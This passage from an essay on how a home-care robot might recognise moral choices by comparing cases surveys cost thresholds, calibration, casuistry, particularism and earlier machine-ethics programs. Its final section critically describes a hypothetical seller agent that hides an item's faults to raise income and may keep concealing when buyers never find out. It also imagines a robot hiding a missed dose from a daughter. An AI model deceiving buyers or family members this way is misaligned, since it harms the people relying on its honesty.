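Adding pf to both sides gives f < p(f + m), so the robot should flag when

p > f/(f + m)

With f = 1 and m = 50, this is 1/51, the 2% given earlier. If p is 5%, the expected loss is 0.95 for flagging and 2.5 for not flagging, so flagging is better even though the situation is probably ordinary.

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the threshold in this way from a table of costs in which correct decisions cost nothing. But the robot has to pause and deliberate whenever it flags something, even if the flag is correct. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people often make mistakes by measuring different costs from different baselines. If every pause costs 1, catching a moral choice saves 49 instead of 50, and the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, which is almost the same as before.

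The quality of the robot's moral judgement matters more, because recognising a moral choice is less valuable if the robot is likely to judge it badly. Suppose its moral reasoner gets half the flagged choices wrong, and each mistake is as bad as a miss. Flagging a moral choice then saves only 24 on average, and the threshold rises to 4%.

The robot would also struggle to put a number on *m*, because a request like "Don't tell my daughter" includes no figure to base it on. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment, which is stated in the request.

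### Turning similarity into probability

The threshold applies to a probability, but so far the robot has calculated only similarities. If those similarities were probabilities, Case B's score of 0.88 would make the missed dose 88% likely to be a moral choice and Case D's score of 0.60 would make it 60% likely to be ordinary, which adds up to more than 100%. The threshold would also be useless, because closing the blinds scores 0.56 against Case A, far above 2%, and the robot would flag that too.

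Another option is to find the *k* nearest cases and use the proportion labelled "moral" as the probability. This estimate is very coarse. Only one of the three cases nearest to the missed dose is moral, which gives a probability of one in three. With any *k* below 50, a single moral case among the neighbours puts the estimate above the 2% threshold.

The designers therefore need to calibrate the scores by checking how often situations with a given score turn out to be moral choices. They might score each situation by its similarity to the nearest moral case minus its similarity to the nearest ordinary one, which gives the missed dose a score of 0.28. Reviewers would label a few thousand logged situations that the robot had not stored as cases, and the designers would count the moral choices in each range of scores. Suppose 30% of situations scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 are moral choices, 4%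 of those between −0.1 and 0, and 0.25% of those below −0.3. With a 2% threshold, the robot should flag a situation that scores −0.05, even though its nearest case is ordinary, but not one that scores −0.4.

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) proposes a related calibration for embeddings, using curves that convert raw scores into the similarity ratings people would give, without reversing the order of the scores. A robot could use these curves to estimate how alike people would find two situations, but it would still need labelled examples to estimate how often such situations are moral choices.

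Calibration is demanding at a threshold as low as 2%, because telling a 1% chance from a 3% chance takes several hundred labelled situations with similar scores. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, designers can use the cost-based threshold without further tuning if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. Labelled examples may not be representative, because reviewers tend to collect a higher proportion of moral choices than occurs in daily life. Elkan shows how to correct for this. For example, if half the examples are moral choices but only one in 200 instructions is, an estimate of 80% from the examples corresponds to about 2% in use.

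Ling and Sheng describe a way to avoid estimating probabilities. The designers try different cut-offs on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost. The scores then only have to rank situations correctly. Reviewers still have to find enough moral choices in the log to compare the cut-offs.

### What the method offers

The designers don't need to define "moral". Aamodt and Plaza cite the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that everyday concepts such as "chair" can't be usefully defined by necessary and sufficient features. A system can represent such a concept by examples instead, and "moral choice" may be one. The labels, features and weights still reflect somebody's view of what counts as moral. But people can express that view one case at a time, and a carer who can't state her knowledge as a rule may still be able to label an example. She can also correct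 the birthday false alarm by relabelling one record, without asking an engineer to rewrite a condition.

It is less clear whether this saves work overall. Watson and Marir argue that gathering case histories is easier than building an explicit model of a subject. Öztürk and Tidemann (2013), in *A review of case-based reasoning in cognition–action continuum*, call filling the first case base by hand daunting and believe the effort involved explains why industry has not adopted the method more widely.

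Aamodt and Plaza describe a project that allows a rough comparison of rule-based and case-based systems. General Dynamics built a rule-based system to help choose valves for ships' pipelines, found it brittle and hard to maintain, and then built a case-based one. Each took about five person-years, even though the developers of the second used the old rules to structure and fill its case base. The company kept using the case-based system and estimated that it cut the cost of handling these problems by about 10%. Choosing valves is a narrow technical task, so the project is weak evidence about moral choices, but it suggests that designers should not expect case-based systems to be easy to build.

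A language model might reduce the work of writing cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a project in which experts suggested ways to vary a few starting cases, and the team used a language model to write the variations. To build a recogniser, someone would also need to label each variation as a moral choice or an ordinary one.

The retrieved case can also serve as an explanation. The robot can tell a carer that it paused because the request resembled a patient's request to hide a fall, and she can object that the resemblance is superficial. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues cite a study by Cunningham and others, which found that such explanations often convince people more than the alternatives do. But a convincing explanation may not be very informative. If the robot shows only Case B, the carer can't see that a routine reminder also scored 0.60. David McSherry argues that such explanations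 should include the points for and against the conclusion. The robot could show Case D beside Case B and point out that the request for secrecy and the effect on the daughter distinguish the two cases.

### What if no case is close?

The nearest case may still be a poor match. Suppose the man refuses to let the robot help him wash, and his lodger complains about the smell. If the health risk is negligible, the values are (0, 0, 1, 1). The nearest case is closing the blinds, at 0.70, just ahead of the refused medicine at 0.66. The robot would copy the label "ordinary" for the poor reason that neither washing nor closing the blinds involves a health risk or a secret.

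The designers can set a minimum similarity, such as 0.75, below which the robot doesn't copy any label. This check detects a new situation only if the robot's features capture what is new about it. A stranger on the phone might persuade the man to send his savings abroad, and the man might ask the robot to make the payment. All four features may be 0 for this request, in which case it would match closing the blinds perfectly.

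When no case is close enough, treating the situation as ordinary risks missing a moral choice that nobody foresaw. Deliberating every time would cause many false alarms in the first weeks, when the case base is small and most situations are new. The threshold calculation suggests a compromise, which is to ask a brief question. Without a close case, the robot has little evidence except the general rate of moral choices. If that is one in 200, *p* is 0.5%, too low to justify full deliberation at a 2% threshold. But if a brief question is only a tenth as bad as a full false alarm, and would reveal the moral choice, the threshold for asking is about 0.2%, so the robot should ask. It could also wait, since the summary doesn't go out until night and leaving the matter open for a few hours does little harm.

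If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the robot needs help from outside the case base. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart disease, used a slower causal model when its stored cases failed to give a correct answer, and then saved the result as a new case. The robot has no comparable model of morality, though it could fall back on written rules. When CBR-Express, a help-desk product from the 1990s, found no good match, it could save the whole transcript as an "unresolved case" for an administrator to solve later and turn into a new case. That works well for printer faults, but in a home the transcript may contain something that the man asked the robot to keep private, so sending it to an administrator would raise another moral choice.

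## Why might moral recognition depend on cases?

Besides the practical advantages of cases, some philosophers argue that moral understanding itself rests on particular cases and that no set of rules could replace it. If they are right, a rule-based recogniser will have gaps however long the engineer works on it. But these philosophers write mostly about judging moral choices, so their arguments need adapting before they apply to noticing them.

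### Clear cases first

Casuistry settles hard moral cases by comparing them with clear ones that people agree on. The word later became an insult for slippery reasoning, and Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to rehabilitate the method in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*. Both had worked with a commission, sponsored by the US Congress, on ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. *Principles, First or Last?*, Gaffney's review of the book, recounts that the eleven commissioners largely agreed on what to recommend but not on the principles behind it. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising typical examples of cruelty, kindness or lying, which even a small child can do.

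A casuist starts with the least ambiguous case, called the paradigm, and arranges other cases between it and the one to be decided. Tallmon (2001), in *Casuistry*, gives Jonsen's example of stopping life support. Doctors need not treat a patient whose brain has died, because nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. Next come patients in a persistent vegetative state, then patients with diminished mental capacity. The paradigm creates a presumption that doctors may stop. As the cases become less like it, the presumption weakens and people disagree more. In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen bases the verdict on these similarities and differences, not merely on applying a theory.

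For recognition, the presumption would be that a situation calls for a moral choice. The paradigm might be a patient who has swallowed a month's tablets and asks his carer to tell nobody. The missed blood thinner resembles this case somewhat, a missed vitamin pill less, and the birthday present least. Designers can start from the clear cases without defining a moral choice.

However, a paradigm case that helps an agent judge moral choices may do little to help it recognise them. When the patient's brain has died, the doctors have little to deliberate about. They face harder choices in cases less like this one, where the presumption is weaker. A robot that stored only clear rights and wrongs, and assumed that nothing was at stake in situations unlike them, would overlook the hardest choices. Its case base also needs situations that people agree are moral choices even though they disagree about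 the answer.

Casuists also usually begin with a case that somebody has already brought to them. *Getting Down to Cases*, a critical account of Jonsen and Toulmin's method, finds problems in picking out the morally significant cases. Jonsen offers clinicians four topics to work through: medical indications, the patient's preferences, quality of life and the wider context. Each leads to further questions, such as whether the patient understands and whether anyone is coercing him. A robot could use the same list, but running through it for every instruction would be slow. Deciding what is relevant also takes practical wisdom, according to Tallmon, and that is the ability the recogniser is supposed to provide.

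Gaffney complains that Jonsen and Toulmin give no reason to think the commissioners' shared verdicts were correct. The same worry applies to the labels that carers give to cases, since carers can agree because they share a blind spot. He also argues that some questions about large social arrangements don't reduce to sets of similar cases. One such question may be whether a care company's robots should report on patients to their families at all, since this wouldn't come up in any single evening with the man and his pills.

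### Features that change their force

Particularism is the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini describes Jonathan Dancy's version as arguably one of the best known and most radical. Many people who believe in principles accept that a promise can be outweighed, but they may still hold that it always counts for something. Dancy denies this, because a feature's moral force can depend on what else is true. For example, a promise made under duress may give no reason to keep it.

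Dancy separates the features that favour an action from the conditions that allow them to do so, as Guarini (2010) explains in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. On this account, freedom from duress could be an "enabling condition". It is not itself a reason to keep a promise, but a promise made under duress gives no reason to keep it. Other facts are "intensifiers", which strengthen an existing reason. Guarini suggests that a victim's innocence may intensify the wrongness of killing.

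Secrecy works similarly for the home-care robot. It counts against leaving the missed dose out of the summary, but in favour of not mentioning the birthday present. A rule about secrecy omits the circumstances that determine which way it counts, and if Dancy is right, the engineer can't complete the rule by adding conditions. Particularism therefore favours comparing whole situations, since a stored case records the secrecy together with the pill, the daughter and the summary.

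A feature that counts for an action in one situation and against it in another still matters morally in both, so a rule that flagged it would recognise the moral choice each time. Errors arise when a feature matters morally in some situations but not in others. Suppose a neighbour looks across every morning and takes the man's open blinds as a sign that he is all right. Closing the blinds is now a moral matter, but a rule-based robot will probably have no rule about blinds. A case-based robot may do no better, because it has stored closing the blinds as an ordinary case and will copy that label unless its description of the situation includes the neighbour's habit.

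### Seeing what a situation requires

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) describes virtue as "an ability to recognize requirements which situations impose on one's behaviour". For example, a kind person notices other people's feelings, but she must also be able to tell when the important fact is that someone has a right, even if respecting it will upset somebody else. In another example, a person misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Other facts about the evening could also have moved him, but he sees the friend's trouble as the salient one.

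McDowell argues that nobody can write this ability down as a code. However subtle the rules are, there will be cases where applying them mechanically seems wrong to the person who wrote them. This can happen even if she hasn't changed her mind, because the rules never fully captured what she thought.

People nevertheless learn the ability from very little. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and talks about why, and the pupil goes on to handle new ones. McDowell thinks the teaching changes which similarities between situations the pupil is sensitive to. He thinks a hidden formula would only make the achievement harder to explain, since the pupil would have to guess the right formula from the same few examples. His account supports cases over rules, because examples can convey something that the teacher cannot state.

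It is less clear how much of this applies to a recogniser. McDowell's claim is about knowing what to do, and a crude code may be good enough for noticing. The rule "Flag every instruction" never misses a moral choice expressed as an instruction, but it raises many false alarms. Designers who mind misses far more than false alarms might still accept a broad rule, even if recognition is also uncodifiable and no code can avoid both kinds of error. McDowell would probably resist separating noticing from judging, because on his account someone who sees the friend's trouble as salient already sees it as a reason to leave the party.

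McDowell's explanation of learning also depends on the pupil being human. The pupil goes on correctly "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life", which includes a shared sense of what is similar to what. McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to show that even arithmetic relies on this shared sense. Someone told to keep adding 2 might write 1,000, 1,004, 1,008 and insist that he was going on in the same way. A robot has only the similarity measure that its designers or training gave it. McDowell therefore gives a good reason to teach people with examples, but he does not show that the same few examples would be enough for a machine.

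### Is a similarity formula just another rule?

The robot's formula gives each feature a fixed weight, so a request for secrecy always adds 0.3 to a situation's similarity to Case B, the patient hiding a fall. Finding the nearest case and copying its label is itself a general rule, since it gives one answer for every combination of the four features. If moral relevance shifts with context in a way that no general rule can capture, the simple case-based recogniser fails along with the rule-based one.

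The problem is less severe than it first looks, because a feature with a fixed weight can still have opposite effects on the label. Suppose the man asks the robot to tell the neighbours about his daughter's divorce. A carer labels this a moral choice, and the robot stores it as Case F, with a third person affected and nothing else. The robot already has the birthday secret as Case E, an ordinary case. All the requests below affect a third person and involve no refusal of care:

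| Request | Health risk | Request for secrecy | Nearest case | Similarity | Label copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell my daughter I missed my pill" | 0.5 | 0 | D: routine dose reminder | 0.90 | ordinary |
| "Don't tell my daughter I missed my pill" | 0.5 | 1 | B: hiding a fall from a nurse | 0.88 | moral |
| "Tell the neighbours about her divorce" | 0 | 0 | F: the divorce | 1.00 | moral |
| "Don't tell her about her present" | 0 | 1 | E: the birthday secret | 1.00 | ordinary |

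Asking for secrecy changes the label from ordinary to moral when the health risk is 0.5, but from moral to ordinary when there is no health risk. This reversal comes from the stored cases, since nobody wrote a rule for it.

The fixed weights cause errors when a feature is irrelevant. Suppose the man makes the request about the divorce on an evening when he has missed his pill, and the robot scores health risk for the evening as a whole. The request now has the same values as the first row of the table. Its similarity to the routine reminder is 0.90 and to Case F is 0.80, so the robot passes the gossip on. A carer comparing the two evenings would ignore the pill, but the formula gives health risk a weight of 0.4 in every comparison.

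The designers could give Case F its own weights, with none for health risk. The request would then match Case F perfectly, but "Tell my daughter I missed my pill" would too, and the robot would raise a false alarm. The robot would need another feature to tell the two requests apart, because no weights can separate situations whose recorded values are identical.

How far particularism threatens such a system depends on which version is true. Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. The milder version holds only that no surveyable standard captures morality, while the stronger version holds that no standard of any length does. Guarini notes that the operating system Debian 4.0 had over 200 million lines of code, enough to fill about 1,000 printed volumes, and that computers might be able to use principles of that length. A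 recogniser with ten thousand cases is in effect an unsurveyable standard, so the milder version allows it. The stronger version rules it out, along with any other program that always gives the same answer to the same input.

### Comparing cases without an exceptionless rule

Some philosophers think that every good comparison relies on a universal principle. Suppose that hiding a fall and hiding a missed dose are both moral choices. Something must make them alike, and if it can be stated as a principle, the robot could store that principle and discard the cases. Bruce Waller defends a view of this kind about analogies in ethics. *A Schema for Arguments by Analogy* quotes him as saying that underlying universal principles are "an integral part" of such analogies.

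Guarini replies in *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments* that some analogical arguments don't fit Waller's scheme, and that the scheme can't properly explain why some analogies are stronger than others. Resemblance between cases comes in degrees, but a universal principle either covers a case or doesn't.

In his 2010 paper, Guarini considers what makes a similarity relevant. Any two people have infinitely many things in common, since neither is identical to one fish, or to two fish, and so on, so something has to limit which similarities count. Guarini is inclined to accept that comparisons need general constraints on relevance, but he thinks it is a further and more contentious step to require a "total" standard, which settles the overall verdict. A "contributory" standard identifies only a feature, such as killing a person, that counts for or against an action.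 Several such standards can supply the dimensions along which people compare cases, without a rule that determines the verdict for every combination of features.

This reply helps case-based recognition more than it helps Dancy. Guarini's paper criticises Dancy, partly because it is unclear how his particularism can explain degrees of similarity, and partly because of evidence from neural networks that classify moral cases. Guarini keeps some general standards but doesn't require them to settle everything. Similarly, a designer who chose health risk and secrecy as features would be claiming that these tend to matter, without claiming to know every situation in which they do.

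Fábio Perin Shecaira has defended Waller's scheme, but *Deduction without dogmas* (2014) objects that his defence would imply that many good analogical arguments are bad. Liao (2024), in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*, argues that an analogical argument has two parts, one that rests on a principle and one that weighs considerations together. On that view, comparing cases would depend only partly on principles.

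### Whose dilemma is it?

A stored case might also fail to help because it happened to somebody else. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that moral dilemmas are problems for particular people. He imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

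Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's thinking shallow, though they would not think the same of someone who used an app to calculate compound interest or took an engineer's advice about a noisy car. Any competent person could work out the interest, but the decision about Adam's father is Adam's own, as any remorse will be. Adam's character and life history also help determine what his dilemma is, so two people in outwardly identical circumstances may face different dilemmas.

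The objection implies that a case base can't settle Adam's decision about life support by supplying another family's. Sparrow does think the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma. But he holds that the weight of that advice depends on the adviser's life and how they speak, which are both lost when a case is stored as a row of feature values.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies by changing the story. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam can't decide, and time is running out. He realises that nobody knew his father better than he did, and that Hal is best placed to tell him what fits his own values. Gogoshin thinks this version invites no moral criticism, since Adam remains responsible for the decision. Hal relies largely on Adam's own cases, so it depends less on whether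 other people's cases apply to him. But a robot trained only on its owner's choices would copy his blind spots. If the man in the home-care example never hesitates to keep things from his daughter, his history contains no case from which the robot could learn to hesitate.

Sparrow's argument is much stronger against machines judging moral dilemmas than against machines noticing them. His thought experiment works only because readers can see, from a short description of a stranger, that Adam faces a moral dilemma. A nurse on the ward could see it too, without knowing what Adam should do, and a record of the episode might help a robot to recognise when to call a person. Sparrow says that his conclusions also bear on machines meant to identify dilemmas and refer them to human supervisors. But his arguments about remorse and moral authority concern making decisions and giving advice, and he offers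 no separate argument that a machine could not detect a dilemma. Gogoshin suggests that a machine could perhaps detect moral significance without being able to feel remorse, but does not explain how.

Personal history can affect whether a request involves a moral choice. In most homes, a man asking a robot to order a bottle of whisky would be making an ordinary request. But if he has promised his daughter that he would stop drinking, a robot that relies on a case from another household could wrongly label the request as ordinary.

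## What have case-based ethics programs shown?

Since the 1990s, researchers have built several programs that compare moral cases. For almost all of these programs, a person had identified the situation as a moral choice before the program received it. The programs therefore show more about how software can compare moral cases than about how it might recognise a moral choice.

In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) call case-based reasoning "noticeably outdated". They attribute its decline to machine learning, which also works from examples but seems to handle large numbers of them better. The older case-based ethics programs are still useful to study because their designers had to specify what a case contains and what makes two cases alike.

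### Helping people compare dilemmas

Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It is meant to help people reason and doesn't choose an answer. In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) represent each case as a network instead of a row of feature values. The network shows who might tell the truth, who would hear it and whom else the decision would affect. It records how these people are related, using about 80 kinds of relationship, and lists the possible actions with the reasons for each. Every reason belongs to one of four general types: fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

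In one example, a young lawyer called Victor has never handled the kind of complex transaction that a client needs, and must decide whether to say so. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit. Truth-Teller compares the two dilemmas in four steps:

1. It aligns the reasons. Victor's reason to disclose his inexperience differs from Terry's reason to enforce the rules of the league, but both are kinds of fairness, so the program links them.
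2. It rates how strong the reasons are. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case, because a lawyer owes a client more than a coach owes the players on other teams.
3. It selects the similarities and differences that matter most to the comparison. Terry would be setting an example of honesty for children, for instance, which is a reason that Victor lacks.
4. It writes the comparison in English.

The finished text gives reasons why Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth, then reasons why Terry does. When the program compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for his next victim's address, it concludes that the dilemmas are difficult to compare because a life is at stake only in Josh's.

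The program has no numerical weights. It ranks one reason above another if the first has more critical consequences, or if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. This avoids having to choose weights, which was a major problem for the home-care robot, but it leaves many pairs of reasons unranked. For example, the program can't rank two reasons if one involves more trust and the other is more altruistic.

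Five ethicists gave grades from 1 to 10 to the program's comparisons of 20 randomly chosen pairs of cases. They also graded two comparisons written by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. They knew that people had written some of the comparisons, but not which ones. The program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, while the human comparisons averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than the weaker human one on all three scales. In a second test, the ethicists graded five comparisons together, each between Victor's case and a different dilemma, and the program's averages rose to 6.7, 6.9 and 7.0.

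These scores are only a rough guide. Two texts are a very small sample of human work, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledge, and the people and the program compared different pairs of cases. One grader, Carson Strong, had published the kind of case-comparison method that the researchers hoped eventually to automate. Several graders complained that the program's comparisons included no "what if?" questions, which are a large part of how people explore a dilemma.

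Truth-Teller played no part in noticing any of these dilemmas, because someone has to notice a moral choice before they can describe it in the program's format. For the home-care robot's evening, they would have to enter the robot as the one who might tell the truth, the daughter as the one who would hear it, and silence as one of the options.

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, dealt with engineering ethics. It drew on the work of a review board at the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. According to Zhong and colleagues, the board had analysed and published 400 scenarios that engineers commonly face, on subjects such as gifts, plagiarism and conflicts of interest. A user enters a case and its ethical question in a structured language that sets out the events in order. SIROCCO matches this description, as a graph, against past cases, then lists sections of the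 engineers' code of ethics, earlier cases and other suggestions that may be relevant.

Recording the events in order has an advantage over using a row of feature values. An engineer who discloses a conflict of interest before bidding for a contract is in a different position from one who discloses it after winning, though the facts are the same in both cases. Zhong and colleagues report, without giving figures, that SIROCCO could not match a human reasoner but retrieved codes and cases much more accurately than most other methods of the time.

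SIROCCO comes closer than Truth-Teller to helping with the second of the three tasks described at the start, which is picking out the morally relevant features. An engineer who asks about a supplier's gift may learn from the list that her situation also involves a duty of disclosure. But engineers consult the program only if they already suspect that something about the gift is wrong, so it won't help those who need the list most, the ones who think the gift is ordinary.

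### Choosing by analogy

MoralDM goes further than the two assistants by choosing an action. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, built it to model how people decide. In one of their examples, taken from a psychology experiment, a convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants still tended not to divert it. Some psychologists explain this by "sacred values", which people refuse to trade off against anything else. When a choice involves a sacred value, people give less attention to the numbers and prefer doing nothing to an action that violates that value.

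A person first rewrites the dilemma in simplified English. Language software then translates it into logical statements, with some human help, and the program uses a fixed set of rules to check them for sacred values. If there are none, the program chooses the action with the highest utility. Otherwise, it chooses the action that doesn't violate the sacred value, unless the utilities differ greatly.

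MoralDM treats two utilities A and B as close when

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

where k runs from 0 to 1. A higher k makes the program less sensitive to numbers. Diverting the convoy has a utility of 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing has a utility of −900. Because causing deaths violates a sacred value, the program raises k from 0 to 1. Dehghani and colleagues say that it then treats the two utilities as close and leaves the convoy alone, as most participants did. But the formula as printed does not give this result. The utilities differ by 1,800, and even with k at 1 the limit is only 900, so the program should divert the convoy. Presumably the working program calculated something slightly different.

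A second module runs alongside the rules and reasons from solved cases. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that compares two descriptions by lining up their relations, such as "this order causes those deaths", and gives less weight to surface details. The module compares the new dilemma with every solved dilemma, keeps the ones that score above a threshold and have the same relationship between their utilities, and picks the choice that most of them support. For the convoy, one match is a dilemma about moving money from a road-safety programme that saves 50 lives a year to one that would save 200. MoralDM had left the money where it was, so by analogy it does not redirect the convoy.

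MoralDM follows its rules when the two modules disagree and uses its cases when the rules give no answer. It can also store each new decision as a case. Dehghani and colleagues report that the program accounts for the results of two psychological studies and improves as it collects examples. They judged it by whether it chose what the participants tended to choose, which may not be right. If nobody checks the decisions it stores, the risk is the same as letting the home-care robot label its own log.

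The check for sacred values is a small rule-based recogniser, because it looks for a morally relevant feature that nobody has pointed out. Dehghani and colleagues also say that comparing a new dilemma with past cases helps determine whether it involves sacred values. No other program described here comes as close to using cases for recognition. If a new situation lines up with one where a life was at stake, the program could infer that a life is at stake again, even if its rules had missed it.

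But MoralDM uses the result only to choose between two ways of deciding a dilemma. When it finds no sacred value, it still treats the situation as a dilemma and compares utilities. It cannot classify a situation as ordinary, and its library contains no ordinary situations. The simplified English also supplies much of what an agent would need to recognise a moral choice. The convoy text includes the facts that people will die, that "you can save them" by giving an order, and that the order will cause other deaths. The home-care robot receives no such description of its evening.

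MoralDM compared each new dilemma with every stored one. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015), Blass and Forbus call this computationally intractable for a memory of human size and implausible as an account of how people think. They extended the program with MAC/FAC, which makes a quick first comparison and lines up the relations only for cases that pass it. They tested the extension under three conditions to find out whether the program should compare a new dilemma with single examples or with generalisations, which merge what several similar cases have in common.

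Generalisations could help or harm a recogniser, depending on which cases it merges. Suppose the home-care robot has stored three moral cases, in which patients ask a carer to hide a fall, a burn and a skipped insulin injection. Merging them might give "a patient asks a carer to conceal a health problem from someone who relies on the carer's reports". That fits the missed blood thinner better than any of the three cases, because it leaves out the fall, the burn and the insulin. If the robot also merged in the birthday present, the result would be "someone asks a carer to keep a secret", which fits moral and ordinary requests equally well. Blass and Forbus compared the two kinds of memory as aids to moral decisions, so their experiment did not test whether either kind can separate moral choices from ordinary ones.

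### Learning which cases are alike

In the programs described so far, people decided what makes two cases similar. Marcello Guarini, whose work on particularism appeared in the previous section, trained a neural network called the Moral Case Classifier that develops its own measure of similarity. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Each description also includes one of six motives and one of eight consequences. In one type of case, Jill allows Jack to die to be free of a burden that someone has forced on her.

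The network receives a case one phrase at a time. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units that process the information, and 24 context units that hold the results from earlier phrases. A single output unit gives the answer, which should be 1 if the action is permissible and −1 if it is not. In a later paper on the network, Guarini describes simulations with 59 training cases and 267 test cases. He trained it to classify each case at every stage of the description, including the end. Earlier work had shown that networks always learned faster this way than by classifying only the whole case, and that some could learn only this way.

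The network learned to classify the cases without any information about which ones were alike. Guarini then treated the activity of its 24 hidden units as coordinates, giving each case a position in a 24-dimensional space where similar cases should lie close together. This is encouraging for designers of case-based systems because it suggests that a program can learn a similarity measure from labels alone, without anyone setting a weight for secrecy or health risk.

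Guarini used these positions to study how an analogy can lead people to reclassify a case. His example is an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She asks you to imagine waking up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Many people think it is permissible to disconnect yourself. Thomson suggests that pregnancy after rape is similar, since in both cases force has made one life depend on another. If the similarity is strong enough, someone who had thought abortion after rape was wrong might change her mind.

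In the network's training data, cases like the violinist's were labelled permissible because they involve allowing someone to die, and otherwise similar cases of killing were labelled impermissible. The network learned to separate the two groups. Yet Guarini argues that one of the killing cases can be seen as closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, depending on how distance is measured. Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure, takes into account how widely each cluster is spread. If a point is equally far, in a straight line, from the centres of two clusters, it is closer by this measure to the cluster that is more spread out in its direction. A network can therefore give a case one label while its internal representation of the case resembles those with the other label, which could be a reason to reconsider the label.

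An earlier version of the project, from 2006, had a second network, the "Metanet", to look for such conflicts. According to Zhong and colleagues, it searched for pairs of similar cases that the first network had classified differently, and flagged the features responsible for the difference. A similar search could help the home-care robot. Its log might store "Don't tell my daughter" as an ordinary instruction, while its case base marks the hidden fall as a moral choice. Flagging the pair would give a carer a reason to look at the instruction again, even if nobody had complained about it.

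The Moral Case Classifier could not have recognised a moral choice. It labels every case permissible or impermissible, and so treats every case as a moral one, and its vocabulary has no phrase for closing the blinds. The way it groups similar cases would also be wrong for this purpose. The most important dimension in Guarini's analysis separates permissible from impermissible cases, a difference that a recogniser should ignore. For example, telling the daughter about the missed pill and hiding it from her are part of the same moral choice, even though they may deserve opposite verdicts.

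### An agent that learns after the sale

The programs described so far give advice or answer test questions, but *Using CBR for Eliciting Applied Ethics of a Domain* (Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, 2009) describes an agent that acts in a shop and learns from the results. The agent is based on their Casuist BDI-Agent architecture. BDI is a common way to program agents by specifying their beliefs, desires (what they aim for) and intentions (what they have settled on doing). The casuist version adds case-based reasoning and a way to score how ethical actions are.

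The seller is a robot or a piece of software, and the buyer is a person. The seller knows its stock and has one goal, which is to increase its income. A sale goes as follows:

1. The buyer asks for an item with properties a, b and c. The seller has only an item with properties a, b and d.
2. The seller searches its memory for a similar situation and finds none.
3. With no case to follow, it chooses an action according to its goal. Concealing the details of the item makes a sale more likely, so it conceals them, and the buyer takes the item.
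4. The buyer later reports how much pleasure and displeasure the purchase caused, and how long each lasted.
5. The agent turns the report into a score and stores the situation, the action and the score as a new case.

Each answer in the report has a value from 0 for "none" to 1 for "very high". In the example, the buyer's pleasure was average (0.6) and lasted an average time (0.6), while the displeasure was high (0.8) but did not last long (0.4). The score is pleasure times its duration, minus displeasure times its duration:

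0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04

A table converts scores into labels, and anything from 0 up to 0.2 is "full unethical". The agent's memory now holds a case in which concealing details to sell more has that label. If a similar situation comes up, the agent will retrieve this case and look for a different action.

The arithmetic doesn't support that lesson, even though it sounds right. A score of 0.04 means the buyer got slightly more pleasure than displeasure from the purchase, but it falls under the table's worst label. A purchase that caused average pleasure for an average time and no displeasure would score 0.36, which the table labels "unethical". One that caused only intense and lasting displeasure would score −1, for which the table has no label. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee say the result is between 0 and 1, but for a single buyer their formula runs from −1 to 1. Rescaled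 to fit the table, 0.04 becomes (0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.52, or "so so".

The third step would remain a problem even with a better table, because an agent that finds no similar case pursues its goal as if that were permitted. The first customer in each new kind of situation may therefore suffer the harm that the agent learns from. A home-care robot built this way would leave the missed dose out of the summary because doing so pleases its owner, and would learn that this was a moral choice only if the daughter found out and complained.

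Relying on feedback creates another problem, because concealment works best when the buyer never discovers it. Suppose the buyer never learns what the item lacks and reports high, long-lasting pleasure. The score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which counts as "ethical", so the agent stores the concealment as an example to repeat. Even when the feedback is bad, the agent returns to its goal to choose a replacement, so it may stop concealing the item's faults and start exaggerating its merits.

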